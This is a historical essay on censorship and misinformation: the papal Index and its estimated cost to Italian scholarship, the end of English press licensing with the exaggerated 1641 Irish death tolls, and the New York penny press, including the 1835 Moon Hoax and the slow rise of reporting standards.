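| List | Chance before the ban | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Paris, 1544 | 2.3% | −1.5 points |
| Louvain, 1546 | 2.6% | −1.3 points |
| Venice, 1549 | 1.9% | −1.4 points |
| Rome, 1559 | 0.5% | −0.5 points |
| Parma, 1580 | 1.1% | −0.6 points |

The Paris index cut the printing of banned authors by about two thirds, and the Venice index cut it by nearly three quarters. Comino, Galasso and Graziano note in *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity* that Venice's printers had faced very little censorship until 1547. The evidence that the Roman Index reduced printing is weaker. The fall is barely statistically significant, and there was no clear drop in the number of editions. By 1559 other Italian lists had been in force for up to ten years, so the Roman Index may have had little left to suppress.

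For most lists, banned and permitted authors had followed similar trends before the ban, so the ban probably caused the change. The lists tended to work better in the territory of the government that issued them. The Church thus regained much of its control where a state would enforce its decisions, and very little elsewhere.

### The cost to Italian scholarship

In the early sixteenth century, scholars in Italy published more than those in most of Europe, but two centuries later they published far less. Blasutto and de la Croix (2023), in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, estimate how much of the decline the Index caused.

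They began by listing people who held posts at Italian universities or belonged to Italian academies between 1400 and 1750. For each person, they counted the publications in today's library catalogs, including later editions, and checked whether the Church had banned any of them. Nearly 3,000 of these scholars had published something. They used the publication count to measure a scholar's quality, although it also reflects fame and how long printers kept reissuing the work.

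| Period | Median publications, all scholars | Median publications, censored scholars | Share censored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1470–1539 | 93 | about 1,180 | 11% |
| 1540–1609 | 73 | about 880 | 8% |
| 1610–1679 | 40 | about 240 | 7% |
| 1680–1749 | 27 | about 170 | 5% |

The first row includes scholars whom the Church banned after their deaths. The Church censored the most widely published authors, but the censored authors' lead over others shrank, as did their number. Blasutto and de la Croix acknowledge that this could mean that talented people moved to safer subjects, that the Church changed its policy, or both. They cite Michelangelo Ricci, a capable mathematician who turned to canon law, as an example of such a move.

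One model built to estimate the harm from censorship treats every book as either compliant with Church teaching or not. Authors learn from the best books of each kind left by the previous generation and draft a new one of each kind. A printer compares the drafts and publishes the more promising one. Censorship hides some non-compliant books from the next generation of authors. Their non-compliant drafts are worse as a result, so printers choose compliant ones more often.

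If *m* is the share of printers producing non-compliant books and *β* is the fraction of those books that censorship hides, the share in the next generation is

(1 − *β*)*m*² ÷ [(1 − *β*)*m*² + (1 − *m*)²].

The share is squared because it both reflects how good such books already are and determines how many of them new authors read. Fitting the model to the Italian data gave a *β* of 18% and a starting share of about 52%. After one generation of 70 years, the share falls to 49% with censorship and rises to 54% without it. By 1680–1749, it is 29% with censorship and 62% without.

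According to the published conclusion, the average natural logarithm of publications per scholar in 1680–1749 would have been 43% higher without censorship. In the model it rises from 4.2 to 6.0, which means a typical scholar would have had about six times as many publications, not 43% more. Roughly half of the loss comes from authors and printers turning to compliant work, and the other half from the missing books. Italy's economic decline accounts for much less. If incomes had held steady, the same average would have been 12% higher.

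Changing the sample, the measure of output or the way censorship works in the model gives results between 27% and 59%. All of these versions keep the same basic structure, which has a tipping point. Without censorship, non-compliant work grows if its share is above 50% and dies out if it is below. With a *β* of 18%, the tipping point moves to 55%. The Italian estimate of 52% falls between these two tipping points, so in the model censorship decides the outcome. If the share had been 49% or 56%, the Index would not have changed whether non-compliant work grew or died out.

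The 52% is an estimate. The data show only how many scholars the Church censored, and the model uses that number to estimate how many others were doing work that it might have censored. A smaller group of such scholars facing harsher censorship could produce the same number of banned authors, so the estimate relies on how fast that number fell. The Church's policy may also have affected that decline.

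Blasutto and de la Croix check their model in two ways. It roughly reproduces the gap in quality between censored and uncensored authors, although they did not fit it to that gap. It also tracks the rise of British scholarship when they set censorship to zero and give Britain a lower starting point. The British check is less convincing because England licensed its own press for much of the period. Censorship plausibly hurt Italian scholarship, since the Church banned many of Italy's leading authors, but the size of the loss is much less certain.

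### Cities that kept printing forbidden authors

Becker and colleagues examined whether censorship slowed city growth. They report that a typical increase in the share of a city's books written by banned authors, from the thirty years before 1550 to the thirty years after, was associated with a 7.5% larger population in 1600. But the formula in their working paper subtracts the later share from the earlier one, which would mean that cities that cut back on banned authors grew faster. They consistently describe the opposite in the text, so the formula may be a slip, but the result needs checking before anyone relies on it.

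Even if the text is right, prosperous cities may have been better able to defy the Church. The comparison also doesn't account for whether a city was Protestant, and Protestant cities had reason to keep printing authors whom Rome had banned. The growth attributed to a free press could therefore have come from other differences between Protestant and Catholic cities.

A comparison among Catholic cities in Germany avoids part of this problem. Catholic cities that printed more banned authors attracted more people who later earned entries in a national biographical dictionary, though the pattern is clear only over intervals of twenty years or more. Protestant cities showed no such link. Scholars may have preferred tolerant Catholic cities, or their arrival may have increased demand for forbidden books.

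## The end of press licensing in England, 1641 and 1695

Protestant England ignored the Roman Index, but it had long required official permission to print a text. This system, known as press licensing, broke down in 1641 along with the king's authority, and civil war began a year later. Parliament rebuilt the system, then let it lapse for good in 1695. The main result of this second lapse was a number of new newspapers.

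### The Stationers' Company and Star Chamber

The crown controlled printing through a guild, the Stationers' Company of London, which Queen Mary chartered in 1557. Its members received a near-monopoly on printing and the power to search for illegal books. A member who entered a title in the company's register had the sole right to print it. The searches protected that right as well as the crown, so the company had a commercial reason to carry them out. Licensers, most of them clergymen, read texts before printing.

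Star Chamber, a court of royal councillors and judges that sat without a jury, punished offenders. In the summer of 1637 it had three puritan authors' ears cut off for attacking the bishops. Within weeks it issued a decree that tightened licensing and limited master printers to twenty.

The system depended on a king who could enforce it. In 1640 Charles I, who had run out of money fighting a rebellion in Scotland, had to call a Parliament full of his critics. In July 1641 Parliament abolished Star Chamber and the church court that had also policed books. *De facto freedom, de facto authority* (Mendle, 1995) describes the collapse that year of a century-old partnership between the crown and the Stationers. The company looked for a new basis for its powers. In a petition to the House of Lords that October, it traced its right of search to an order the Lords had made in March and to long custom,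 and did not mention the crown or Star Chamber.

By then its searchers faced people who did not care about its rules. One searcher reported finding at least a hundred pamphlets in one man's house. The new trade drew in disobedient members of the company, printers from outside it, street hawkers and young writers, several of whom had dropped out of Cambridge.

The number of surviving titles rose from 2,177 in 1641, already a record, to 4,188 in 1642. The historian David Cressy, quoted in Clegg's *The end of censorship* (2009), says England did not reach that total again until the eighteenth century. Most historians attribute the rise to the end of censorship, but the book historians D. F. McKenzie and Sheila Lambert think it explains less than is usually claimed. McKenzie pointed out that a count of titles treats a one-sheet pamphlet and a thick volume as equals, so printers who switched from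 long books to short ones would produce more titles without using more paper. Lambert doubted that the Stationers had kept much political writing out of print before 1641, which would mean there was less control to lose.

The count may also reflect what people saved. George Thomason, a London bookseller, had begun collecting pamphlets, and he owned 721 of the titles from 1641 and 2,134 from 1642. Without the titles he owned, the rise is 41% instead of 92%. This overcorrects, since many of them survive in other copies, but the size of the increase clearly depends a good deal on one man's collecting. Demand also changed in 1642, as king and Parliament prepared for war and people wanted news.

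### Reports of the Irish rebellion

Much of that news came from Ireland. On the night of October 22, 1641, Catholic landowners in Ulster, the northern province, began seizing forts. A generation earlier the crown had confiscated much of the province from Catholics and settled English and Scottish Protestants there. The leaders seem to have planned a quick takeover, but their followers began robbing, stripping and killing settlers, and government troops killed Catholics in return. At Portadown rebels forced about a hundred prisoners off a bridge into the River Bann.

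London printers sold the story under titles such as *Bloudy Newes from Ireland* and *Worse and Worse Newes from Ireland*. Most of these pamphlets were a single sheet folded into a few small pages, according to *Constructing Discord* (1997), a study of the English response to the rebellion. Some of the atrocity stories were invented, and in November Parliament jailed a publisher who admitted paying for them. In 1642 a rival pamphleteer denounced the rest as false.

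Officials also spread alarming reports. Soon after the rebellion began, the Earl of Leicester, who headed the king's government in Ireland, brought Parliament letters from Dublin. He added that some rebels had confessed to a plan to kill every Protestant man, woman and child, according to a contemporary record on British History Online. In December the Dublin government appointed eight Protestant clergymen, led by Henry Jones, the dean of Kilmore, to take sworn statements, or depositions, from refugees. By March 8, 1642, they had collected 641. Jones took a report to London, and the House of Commons ordered it printed as soon as he presented it.

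This report, *A Remonstrance of Divers Remarkable Passages*, consists mainly of a 12-page narrative and 62 pages of extracts from 78 statements. Kelsey (2024), in *Colonialist intervention in a metropolitan revolution*, compared the extracts with the originals. More than a third came from the clergymen's first full week of work, which suggests that the clergymen planned such a report early on. Twenty of the extracts mention rebels' claims to be acting on the authority of the king or queen. The claims were false, and one rebel leader, Sir Phelim O'Neill, had published a forged royal commission. About 90% of this material is cited to support another point, so a reader who looked up the evidence for a massacre would also learn that the killers had claimed to act for the king. The published extracts leave out William Clarke, the only survivor of the Portadown killings to testify, although the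 clergymen had meant to include him.

Kelsey concludes that officials in Dublin wanted to damage Charles, who had been offering concessions to Catholics, and to help his opponents in Parliament. The manuscript that Jones carried to London is lost, so some of the editing could have happened there, but the pattern of the extracts is still hard to explain as an accident. The extracts had a serious effect. In April Charles announced that he would go to Ireland himself, with weapons from the arsenal at Hull. The struggle for control of that town helped to start the civil war.

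The best-known death toll, 154,000, came too late for the *Remonstrance*. It appears in the *Deposition of Robert Maxwell*, which Maxwell, a clergyman from County Armagh, swore in August 1642 after months among the rebels. He had heard that the rebels told their priests to count the dead, so that nobody could later accuse them of more murders than they had committed. The count had supposedly reached that total in March, but he had not dared to ask whether it covered Ulster or all of Ireland. Ulster's British population in the mid-1630s was probably not much above 34,000, according to the historian John McCavitt, quoted in Newry Journal's *1641 Revolt*. A London pamphlet of 1679, *A Collection of Certain Horrid Murders in Several Counties of Ireland*, rounded Maxwell's figure to 150,000 and placed all the deaths in "the North."

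Sir John Temple's *Irish Rebellion* (1646) gave an even larger number, more than 300,000. This total included people whom the rebels had driven from their homes, but many later writers treated it as a count of murders. Temple, a senior judge and member of the Irish privy council, took most of his evidence from the *Remonstrance* and its sequel, as Clarke notes in *The '1641 massacres'*. According to Library Ireland's *Sir John Temple*, only fourteen of the eighty witnesses he cited described things they had seen themselves.

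Ferdinando Warner, an English clergyman, was the first scholar to study the depositions in detail, and he published his results in the 1760s. The Ancient Order of Hibernians (2011), an Irish Catholic society, quotes his totals. The table compares them with the earlier figures, with the range in RTÉ's *What happened during the Irish rebellion of 1641?*, and with an estimate by John Morrill for the University of Cambridge.

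| Source | Number | People counted |
|---|---|---|
| Maxwell, 1642 | 154,000 | Killed, in Ulster or in all of Ireland |
| Temple, 1646 | over 300,000 | Protestants killed, otherwise "destroyed" or driven out |
| Warner, 1760s | 4,028 | Killed |
| Warner, 1760s | 8,000 | Dead from cold, sickness and ill treatment |
| Morrill | 4,000 | Killed by violence |
| Morrill | 6,000 | Dead after rebels drove them out in winter |
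| RTÉ | 4,000–12,000 | Dead on all sides |

Warner based just over half of his figure of 4,028 on what he considered positive evidence and the rest on reports. Aidan Clarke, a leading authority on the depositions, has argued that the modern consensus of about 4,000 has no basis in the evidence, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Marking the 400th Anniversary of the Ulster Plantation* (2009). The true number is unknown, but the population figures rule out 154,000 deaths in Ulster.

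### The reports and the conquest of Ireland

The atrocity stories helped the English justify funding and carrying out a conquest. In March 1642 the Adventurers' Act invited investors to lend money for an army in return for land that Parliament would confiscate from the rebels. Parliament had taken up the scheme in February, so the *Remonstrance* cannot have prompted it, though earlier reports may have. The civil war delayed the invasion. The 1641 Depositions Project's *1641 Depositions Timeline* records that the new republic ordered the publication of the depositions in May 1649, a few months after the execution of Charles I, and that Oliver Cromwell landed at Dublin with an army in August.

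Cromwell's soldiers killed most of the garrison at Drogheda, and some civilians. He defended the killing as God's judgment on "barbarous wretches" who had shed innocent blood. But Drogheda had held out against the rebels in 1641 and 1642, and many of the soldiers who died there were English royalists. The story of the massacre had become a reason to punish people who had no part in it. According to Morrill, about 40% of Ireland's land passed from Irish Catholics to English Protestants after the war.

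The republic probably invaded Ireland mainly because it feared that royalists would use the island as a base and because it owed land to its investors, rather than because of the reports. Some of the officials behind the *Remonstrance* had also been pressing for more confiscation for about fifteen years. The reports more plausibly affected how harshly the English treated the Catholic population, because such accounts made it easy to see all Catholics as accomplices to murder.

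Licensing would have stopped some of the cheap pamphlets, but it would hardly have stopped the *Remonstrance*, which the House of Commons itself sent to the printer. Temple's history came out three years after Parliament brought licensing back.

### The order of 1643 and Milton's objections

Parliament restored licensing in June 1643, during the civil war. The Stationers' Company had asked for it in a petition written by Henry Parker, one of Parliament's best pamphleteers. Under the new order, a book needed approval from a licenser appointed by Parliament and an entry in the company's register. Officers could search for unlicensed presses, destroy them and arrest the people who used them. Critics thought the order hardly different from the Star Chamber decree of 1637. Mendle judges it only partly successful.

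The poet John Milton, who supported Parliament in the war, had published an unlicensed tract in favor of divorce, and the Stationers complained about him. In November 1644 he replied with *Areopagitica*, also unlicensed. He argued that the Greeks and Romans had suppressed some books after publication, but that licensing came from popes and the Inquisition, and a Protestant Parliament should be ashamed to copy it. In Italy he had met the aged Galileo, who was a prisoner for his views on astronomy, and had heard scholars complain that censorship had harmed Italian learning.

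Milton also thought the order could not work. He pointed out that a royalist newspaper circulated in London every week despite it. To protect morals, he argued, Parliament would have to license songs, dances and conversation as well. Licensers would need to be unusually learned, but such people would not want to spend their days reading bad manuscripts, so the job would go to the ignorant or the corrupt. Even a good licenser would tend to pass only what people already believed.

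Milton's deepest arguments were that nobody has the whole truth yet, so a licenser may reject a piece of it that looks like error, and that people who have never faced a bad argument hold their beliefs only out of habit. He was confident that truth would win an open debate: "who ever knew Truth put to the worse, in a free and open encounter?"

The Irish death tolls are a strong counterexample. An early Catholic pamphleteer pointed out that the usual figures exceeded the number of Protestants in Ireland, according to History Ireland's *What about Islandmagee?*. Printers still kept reissuing Temple's book for generations, as the 1641 Depositions Project's *Memory of 1641* describes. Milton could have answered that the encounter was not open, because few readers could see the evidence. The 1679 pamphlet referred doubters to the original volumes, which a government clerk in Dublin held. Scholars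 could study them properly only after Trinity College received them in 1741.

*Areopagitica* was less absolute than its reputation suggests. Milton would not have tolerated Catholic books, and in 1651 he became the licenser of a government newspaper. He also accepted punishment after publication. He praised an earlier order of Parliament that required only that the printer's name, and preferably the author's, be registered. If a book without a registered name proved harmful, he was content for the authorities to burn it and hand those responsible to the executioner. England eventually adopted a similar arrangement.

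### The lapse of 1695

After the monarchy returned, the Licensing Act of 1662 restored most of the old rules for a limited term, and Parliament had to keep renewing it. In 1695 the House of Commons left it off a list of expiring laws to be renewed. When the Lords put it back, the Commons sent them eighteen objections, nearly all of them practical. They complained that the Stationers extorted money from other publishers, that officials searched houses under sweeping warrants, and that imported books went moldy while they waited at the customs house. The Lords gave way, and the Act lapsed.

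The philosopher John Locke had been advising one of the members who opposed the act. Locke wrote that a man should be free to print whatever he was free to say, and be "answerable for the one, just as he is for the other." He wanted each book to name its printer or author so that the courts would know whom to pursue.

Supporters of licensing predicted that ending it would bring sedition and heresy, and the Stationers predicted that piracy would ruin them. Both predictions were partly right. Within about a year of the end of licensing, John Toland published *Christianity Not Mysterious*, which denied that true religion could contain anything above reason, and in 1698 Parliament passed a new law against blasphemy. Cheap unauthorized editions became common. Ministers and bishops backed several bills to restore some control before publication, but none passed.

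Newspapers changed the most. For much of the previous thirty years, the government's *London Gazette* had faced little lawful competition. Within months of the lapse, London had three new papers, each appearing three times a week. Norwich had a paper by 1701, and London's first successful daily, the *Daily Courant*, began in 1702. Its publisher promised to name the foreign newspaper behind each report and to leave comment to the readers. Naming the source was a small form of certification, since it helped readers judge how far to trust a report.

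Printers no longer needed permission to publish, but the state could still punish them afterward. Seditious libel, the crime of publishing something that brought the government into contempt, did not depend on licensing, and truth was no defense. Juries generally decided only whether the accused had published the words, while judges decided whether the words were criminal, so printers had to guess what a judge would allow. In 1703 a court sent Daniel Defoe to the pillory for a pamphlet in which he mocked the enemies of Protestant dissenters by posing as one. In 1719 the government hanged a teenage printer, John Matthews, for treason over a pamphlet that supported a rival claimant to the throne.

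Seditious libel law was a poor replacement for screening if the aim was accuracy. It protected the government from criticism, whether true or false, and did nothing for readers who had believed a false report about anyone else. It would have posed little threat to the Irish reports of 1642, because officials had produced them.

The Copyright Act of 1710 addressed piracy by giving authors, or the booksellers who bought their rights, the sole right to print a new book for fourteen years, with another fourteen if the author was still alive. Owners of existing books got twenty-one years. To sue a pirate under the act, an owner had to have entered the book in the Stationers' register. Defoe had linked this right to liability in 1704, arguing that it was unfair to punish authors for their bad books while pirates took the profits of their good ones. The act made it worthwhile to put a name to a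 book, and the authorities could use that name to identify whom to charge. This was less help with the most dangerous writing, since the author of a seditious pamphlet had no wish to register it.

### Political crisis as an explanation

The difference between 1641 and 1695 may owe more to politics than to licensing. In 1641 the king had lost a war with the Scots, Ireland was in revolt, and Charles and Parliament were fighting over who would command the army. Many people were ready to believe in plots, and politicians on both sides had reasons to encourage that belief. In 1695 England was at war with France, and early in 1696 the government uncovered a plot to assassinate William III. But king and Parliament agreed on who commanded the army, and the courts were working.

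The Licensing Act expired in the middle of 1679, and Parliament did not revive it until 1685. This temporary lapse helps to separate the two explanations. In the autumn of 1678, while the act was still in force, a disgraced clergyman named Titus Oates accused Catholics of conspiring to murder Charles II. By February 1679 several innocent men had been executed on invented evidence. Licensing had not prevented the panic, because Oates made his accusations to the king's council and to Parliament, and judges and politicians accepted them. Print then helped to sustain the fear. The pamphlet that rounded Maxwell's figure presented the Irish killings as a warning of what the new conspiracy would have done.

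The effects of the political crisis and the end of licensing are hard to separate in 1641, because the crisis destroyed the licensing system. When Parliament abolished Star Chamber that year, it removed both the main support for licensing and a court that punished authors after publication. Parliament could still jail printers, but it was in conflict with the king and had reasons to tolerate attacks on him. In 1695 only the requirement to get permission before printing ended. The judges and the libel law remained, and within fifteen years the Stationers had a partial substitute for their old rights.

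Print could still contribute to violence after 1695. In November 1709 the clergyman Henry Sacheverell preached against Protestant dissenters at St. Paul's Cathedral, and the printed sermon sold perhaps 100,000 copies. The government put him on trial before the House of Lords. In March 1710 his supporters wrecked dissenters' meeting houses across London, nearly four months after the sermon but only days into the trial.

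## The penny press in New York and the slow rise of reporting standards

In the early 1830s, anyone in New York could publish a newspaper without a license, but few people could afford to buy one. A daily cost six cents a copy or ten dollars a year, when a laborer earned roughly a dollar a day. The city had about a quarter of a million people, and its eleven dailies together sold about 26,500 copies. On September 3, 1833, a 23-year-old printer named Benjamin Day began selling the New York *Sun* for one cent. Within two years he claimed that it outsold every other daily in the world.

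### How a one-cent paper made money

Day filled part of the first issue with police news and advertisements copied from the six-cent papers. He then hired George Wisner, an unemployed printer, to attend the police court, which opened at four in the morning. Wisner's reports of drunks, thieves and wife-beaters took up much of the paper, while national politics often got only a few lines.

The older papers went mainly to subscribers, and most of their publishers thought it undignified to look for new ones. Day advertised for unemployed people to sell the *Sun* in the street, and the first to apply was a ten-year-old boy. Carriers who delivered to homes paid 67 cents for a hundred copies and kept what they made above that. By 1835, after Day had enlarged the paper, the newsprint alone cost 80 cents per hundred copies. If the carriers' price had not changed, he was losing money on every copy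 they took, and advertising had to make up the difference. Advertisers would pay for a large audience, and steam-powered presses let him print enough copies to reach one.

### What the six-cent papers had been doing

The newspapers that came before the penny press did little to keep falsehoods from the public, so its rise was not clearly the loss of a gatekeeper. Some were merchants' sheets, which probably took care over prices and ship arrivals because their readers would have noticed mistakes. The others were political papers that parties paid for. Thomas Jefferson, as secretary of state, used government money to pay an editor who attacked his opponents (Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin, 2006, *The Rise of the Fourth Estate*). As late as 1850, 95% of American daily and weekly papers claimed loyalty to a party, according to a historian quoted in *Measuring the Partisan Behavior of U.S. Newspapers,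 1880 to 1980* (Hirano and Snyder, 2024). Party editors often screened the news for its effect on the party.

Editors of the older papers felt obliged to vouch for the advertisements they printed, according to the Museum of Hoaxes' *The Great Moon Hoax*. Penny editors accepted advertisements from anyone who paid, including patent-medicine sellers, and left readers to judge the claims.

### The riots of 1834

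James Watson Webb's *Courier and Enquirer* was the largest of the six-cent papers. In October 1833, when the *Sun* was a month old, Webb's paper urged opponents of abolition to go to the founding meeting of a New York anti-slavery society, and a hostile crowd turned up. Over the following months, Webb and William Leete Stone, who edited the six-cent *Commercial Advertiser*, accused abolitionists of promoting marriage between black and white people.

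In July 1834 black New Yorkers celebrating the end of slavery in the state fought with white members of a music society over the use of a chapel. Webb's paper blamed the celebrants. Over several nights, crowds sacked the house of the abolitionist merchant Lewis Tappan, wrecked a black Episcopal church and attacked black families' homes, until the militia restored order.

The *Sun* condemned the rioters, though many of them probably read it. Wisner, who by then owned half the paper, was an abolitionist. But he and Day helped start one of the disturbances by printing a notice that the English stage manager of the Bowery Theatre, who had supposedly damned the Yankees, would appear that evening. About five hundred people gathered, broke in and stopped the play.

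The riots are the most serious harm connected with New York newspapers in these years, and the worst incitement came from the established papers. The timing does seem to fit the instability claim, since the riots came ten months after the *Sun* appeared. But white crowds also attacked black residents of Philadelphia that August, before the city had a successful penny paper. Competition for jobs and hostility to abolition had made such violence likely in both cities, so it is hard to measure how much even the older papers were to blame.

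### The Moon Hoax of August 1835

In the summer of 1835 Day hired Richard Adams Locke, an English journalist who had written a popular series for him about a murder trial. Day had sold 10,000 copies of that series as a pamphlet and wanted more long articles like it. On August 25 the *Sun* began a six-part account of discoveries by Sir John Herschel, a famous British astronomer. The paper said Herschel had used a giant telescope in South Africa to see bison on the moon, then beavers that walked upright and used fire, and finally people with bat wings.

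Locke made the story plausible by attaching it to things readers knew were real. Herschel was in South Africa, charting the southern stars. The articles supposedly came from a supplement to the *Edinburgh Journal of Science*, which had been a real journal. Locke also promised a later volume with statements from clergymen who had visited the observatory. Heinrich Kramer had similarly used a papal bull to recommend his manual for witch-hunters. Both endorsements came from respected authorities most readers could not consult. Writing to Britain and getting a reply took weeks, and Day said a medical gentleman from Scotland had supplied the only copy of the supplement.

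Astronomers also still disagreed about whether there was life on the moon. Most evidence suggested that the moon had no air, but several prominent Germans had discussed how to signal to its inhabitants. Thomas Dick, a popular Scottish writer on astronomy and religion, had calculated that it had 4.2 billion inhabitants. Locke later said he had been making fun of Dick.

Most of the other New York papers reprinted the story, and close to 100,000 copies were in print within a week. The papers that reprinted it did not necessarily believe it. The Museum of Hoaxes counted seven skeptics, four believers and three unclear cases among the city's leading papers. Day printed favorable comments from other papers but cut some of them misleadingly. He quoted the *Commercial Advertiser* as finding "marks of transatlantic origin" and left out the sentence before, which said that any man of common sense should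 see through the deception.

The skeptics included Stone, who wrote that comment, and Webb, whose paper ignored its rival's moon story. Yet both men had printed false reports about their political enemies, and thirteen months earlier they had helped inflame the city against abolitionists.

Nobody knows how many ordinary readers believed the story. Edgar Allan Poe, who thought Locke had stolen the idea from him, wrote in 1846 that not one person in ten had doubted it. Others who remembered the hoax said much the same, but most of them wrote years later, when people retold it to show how gullible the public had been.

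### How rivals exposed it

The *Journal of Commerce*, a six-cent paper, called the story an American invention, probably on August 28. According to a much later account, Locke had confessed to one of its reporters over a drink. On August 31, the day of the last installment, James Gordon Bennett of the *Herald*, another penny paper, pointed out that the *Edinburgh Journal of Science* had stopped publishing two years earlier, so it could not have had a supplement in 1835. He also named Locke as the author.

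Bennett responded quickly, but he was a competitor with a reason to embarrass the *Sun*, and other editors ignored his point about the journal. A month later, papers arriving from the West were still carrying the story. Day and Locke did not retract it. On September 16 the *Sun* announced that it could not call the story a hoax until British newspapers confirmed it was one. In the same editorial, which Black quotes in *In Defense of Vespertilio-homo*, Day claimed that the story had usefully distracted people from the quarrel over slavery. Locke publicly took credit in 1836, after he had left the paper.

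Many histories say that the hoax raised the *Sun*'s circulation from 8,000 to 19,360, and Black writes that it nearly doubled. The paper's own figures do not support this. It had claimed 8,000 in April 1834, sixteen months before the hoax, and, according to American Heritage, 15,000 in the middle of 1835. On August 13, twelve days before the first installment, Day boasted of selling 26,000 copies of the previous day's issue, but that day was unusual because a fire had destroyed the *Herald*'s press. The 19,360 he announced during the hoax was probably close to normal for that month. All these numbers are boasts by a publisher who sold advertising, but they make a sudden jump unlikely. Day did profit from selling the whole story as a pamphlet, which, according to a writer in 1859, sold 60,000 copies in less than a month.

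The damage was small. Readers spent a shilling on the pamphlet, and Herschel complained to his aunt that people had "pestered" him about the hoax in four languages. Locke lost some credibility. When he announced in another paper in 1838 that he had found the lost diary of an African explorer, no other editor repeated the claim because, as Poe explained, Locke's columns were by then "a suspected district." Once editors knew who had fooled them, they could refuse to reprint his stories, which protected readers without anyone having to inspect the article before it went to press.

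The owners of the six-cent papers had warned of worse, but their complaint about the "inutility and dangerous tendency" of the penny papers, quoted by Big Think, is too vague to count as foresight.

### Whether newspapers caused the war of 1898

The most serious accusation against sensational newspapers is that they helped push the United States into war with Spain at the end of the century. William Randolph Hearst's New York *Journal* and Joseph Pulitzer's New York *World* competed with huge headlines and stories of Spanish cruelty in Cuba, where rebels had been fighting for independence since 1895. On February 15, 1898, the American battleship *Maine* blew up in Havana harbor, killing more than 260 men. The *Journal* blamed Spain almost at once. The United States went to war in April, and in May Hearst asked readers on his front page how they liked "the *Journal*'s war."

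The best-known evidence is a telegram that Hearst supposedly sent in 1897 to Frederic Remington, an artist working for him in Cuba. In the story, Remington wanted to leave because there was no war to draw, and Hearst replied that Remington should furnish the pictures and he would furnish the war. W. Joseph Campbell thinks the exchange almost certainly never happened. It first appeared in a 1901 memoir by James Creelman, a reporter who was in Europe at the time. Nobody has found the telegram, Hearst denied sending it, and Spanish censors would probably have stopped it. The exchange also makes little sense, because Cuba was already at war and Hearst had sent Remington there to draw it.

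Campbell also rejects the larger claim that these newspapers caused the war. He found almost nothing in the private papers of President McKinley's officials to suggest that the newspapers influenced them, and many editors outside New York did not follow Hearst's lead. Spain and the United States were deadlocked over Cuban independence. Spanish commanders had forced rural Cubans into garrisoned towns, where hunger and disease killed at least 100,000. In March a naval court of inquiry concluded that a mine had sunk the *Maine*, but a 1976 study led by an American admiral found that an accident inside the ship was more likely. The official inquiry may therefore have misled the public more than Hearst did.

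Although the officials' papers do not mention the newspaper coverage, it could still have influenced policy through Congress. Members were pressing McKinley to act, and they had to answer to voters who read newspapers. The coverage may have made compromise harder, but there is little evidence that the United States would have stayed out of Cuba without it.

By 1898 the penny press was 65 years old, so its newness cannot explain why exaggerated stories still appeared. Competition encouraged papers to exaggerate, but it sometimes also led them to expose each other's exaggerations. In 1897 the *Journal* printed a Remington drawing of male Spanish officials searching a naked Cuban woman on an American ship. The *World* found one of the passengers, who said that women had done the searching in private.

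### The growth of independent newspapers

The penny papers had boasted of political independence because readers and advertisers paid for them, but most city dailies remained tied to a party for decades. Gentzkow and colleagues used newspaper directories to trace the shift toward independence in 152 large cities. The first and third columns of figures in the table count every paper listed as independent, including "independent-Republican" and "independent-Democratic" papers. The other two columns exclude papers with these party labels.

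| Year | Independent share of dailies | Strictly independent | Independent share of circulation | Strictly independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1870 | 11% | 11% | 26% | 26% |
| 1880 | 30% | 26% | 53% | 51% |
| 1890 | 35% | 26% | 51% | 46% |
| 1900 | 34% | 26% | 42% | 39% |
| 1910 | 45% | 34% | 52% | 41% |
| 1920 | 62% | 40% | 73% | 44% |

The commonly cited rise in independent papers, from 11% to 62%, uses the broader definition of independence and includes a long pause after 1880. Strictly independent papers had a smaller share of circulation in 1920 than in 1880. Until 1910, most of the growth under the broader definition came from new papers that began as independents. In the 1910s, more came from party papers that changed their label.

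A paper could call itself independent and still be biased, so Gentzkow and colleagues also looked at language. They counted the newspaper pages that contained words beginning with "slander" and divided by the number that contained "January," a neutral word, to allow for changes in the amount of newsprint. The ratio fell from about one to twelve in the 1850s to one to thirty by the 1920s.

They then compared the coverage of two scandals. In 1872 the *Sun*, under a different owner, published a letter suggesting that a congressman had bribed leading politicians, nearly all Republicans, with shares in Crédit Mobilier, a railroad construction company. In 1922 a financial paper revealed that the government had quietly leased a naval oil reserve at Teapot Dome in Wyoming. The interior secretary, Albert Fall, had taken money from the oilmen. For each scandal the economists read every article that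 seventeen papers printed in two short periods. They counted words such as "lie" in the first two paragraphs, as a sign that a paper was dismissing the charge, and "we," as a sign of opinion in a news story.

In the first weeks of the Crédit Mobilier scandal, Republican papers that supported President Grant used "lie" or a synonym 1.6 times per article, compared with 0.3 times in Democratic and anti-Grant papers. One pro-Grant paper called the charge a libel "invented by knaves" and "retailed by fools." Four of the eight pro-Grant Republican papers did not report the letter that month except by allusion, and the other four were about two weeks late. Such language had practically disappeared from coverage of Teapot Dome, but three Republican papers still printed nothing about the leases in the first weeks, and three others printed only one of the eight main facts. News stories had become calmer,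 but an editor could still leave out news that hurt the party. Readers were better off mainly because more cities now had an independent paper that would print such news.

### Why independence began to pay

Gentzkow and colleagues explain the change with a simple model of an editor who has a story that would hurt the paper's own side. Printing it attracts *C* extra readers. Each brings in *a* in advertising and costs *c* in paper and ink. The story's political value is *θ*, which is negative if it hurts the paper's side, and *r* is how much the owner cares about that, or how much a politician will pay. The editor prints the story if

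*C*(*a* − *c*) + *rθ* > 0.

Suppose printing the story would cost the owner $50 in political favors and each extra reader brings in two cents of profit. If the story draws 1,000 extra readers, the paper earns $20 from them, so the editor drops it. If it draws 10,000, the paper earns $200, so the editor prints it.

The changes in costs and audiences fit the economists' explanation. The real price of newsprint fell by about four fifths between 1870 and 1910 as mills switched from rags to wood pulp. National daily circulation rose from 2.6 million in 1870 to 33 million in 1920, and independent papers gained most in the cities that grew fastest. The economists estimate that population growth accounts for about a third of the increase in independent papers' share of circulation. They attribute much of the rest to lower costs and more advertising, but they did not separate those effects. Their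 model also assumes that the political damage from a story does not depend on how many people read it, although a politician might well pay more to keep a scandal out of a paper with a million readers.

### Journalism schools and a code of ethics

Journalists began to formalize their standards after much of this change had taken place. The University of Missouri opened a school of journalism in 1908, and Columbia opened one in 1912 with money from Pulitzer, whose *World* had helped make sensational news profitable. In 1923 the new American Society of Newspaper Editors adopted a code of ethics that called for accuracy, impartiality, headlines supported by their articles, and prompt correction of serious mistakes.

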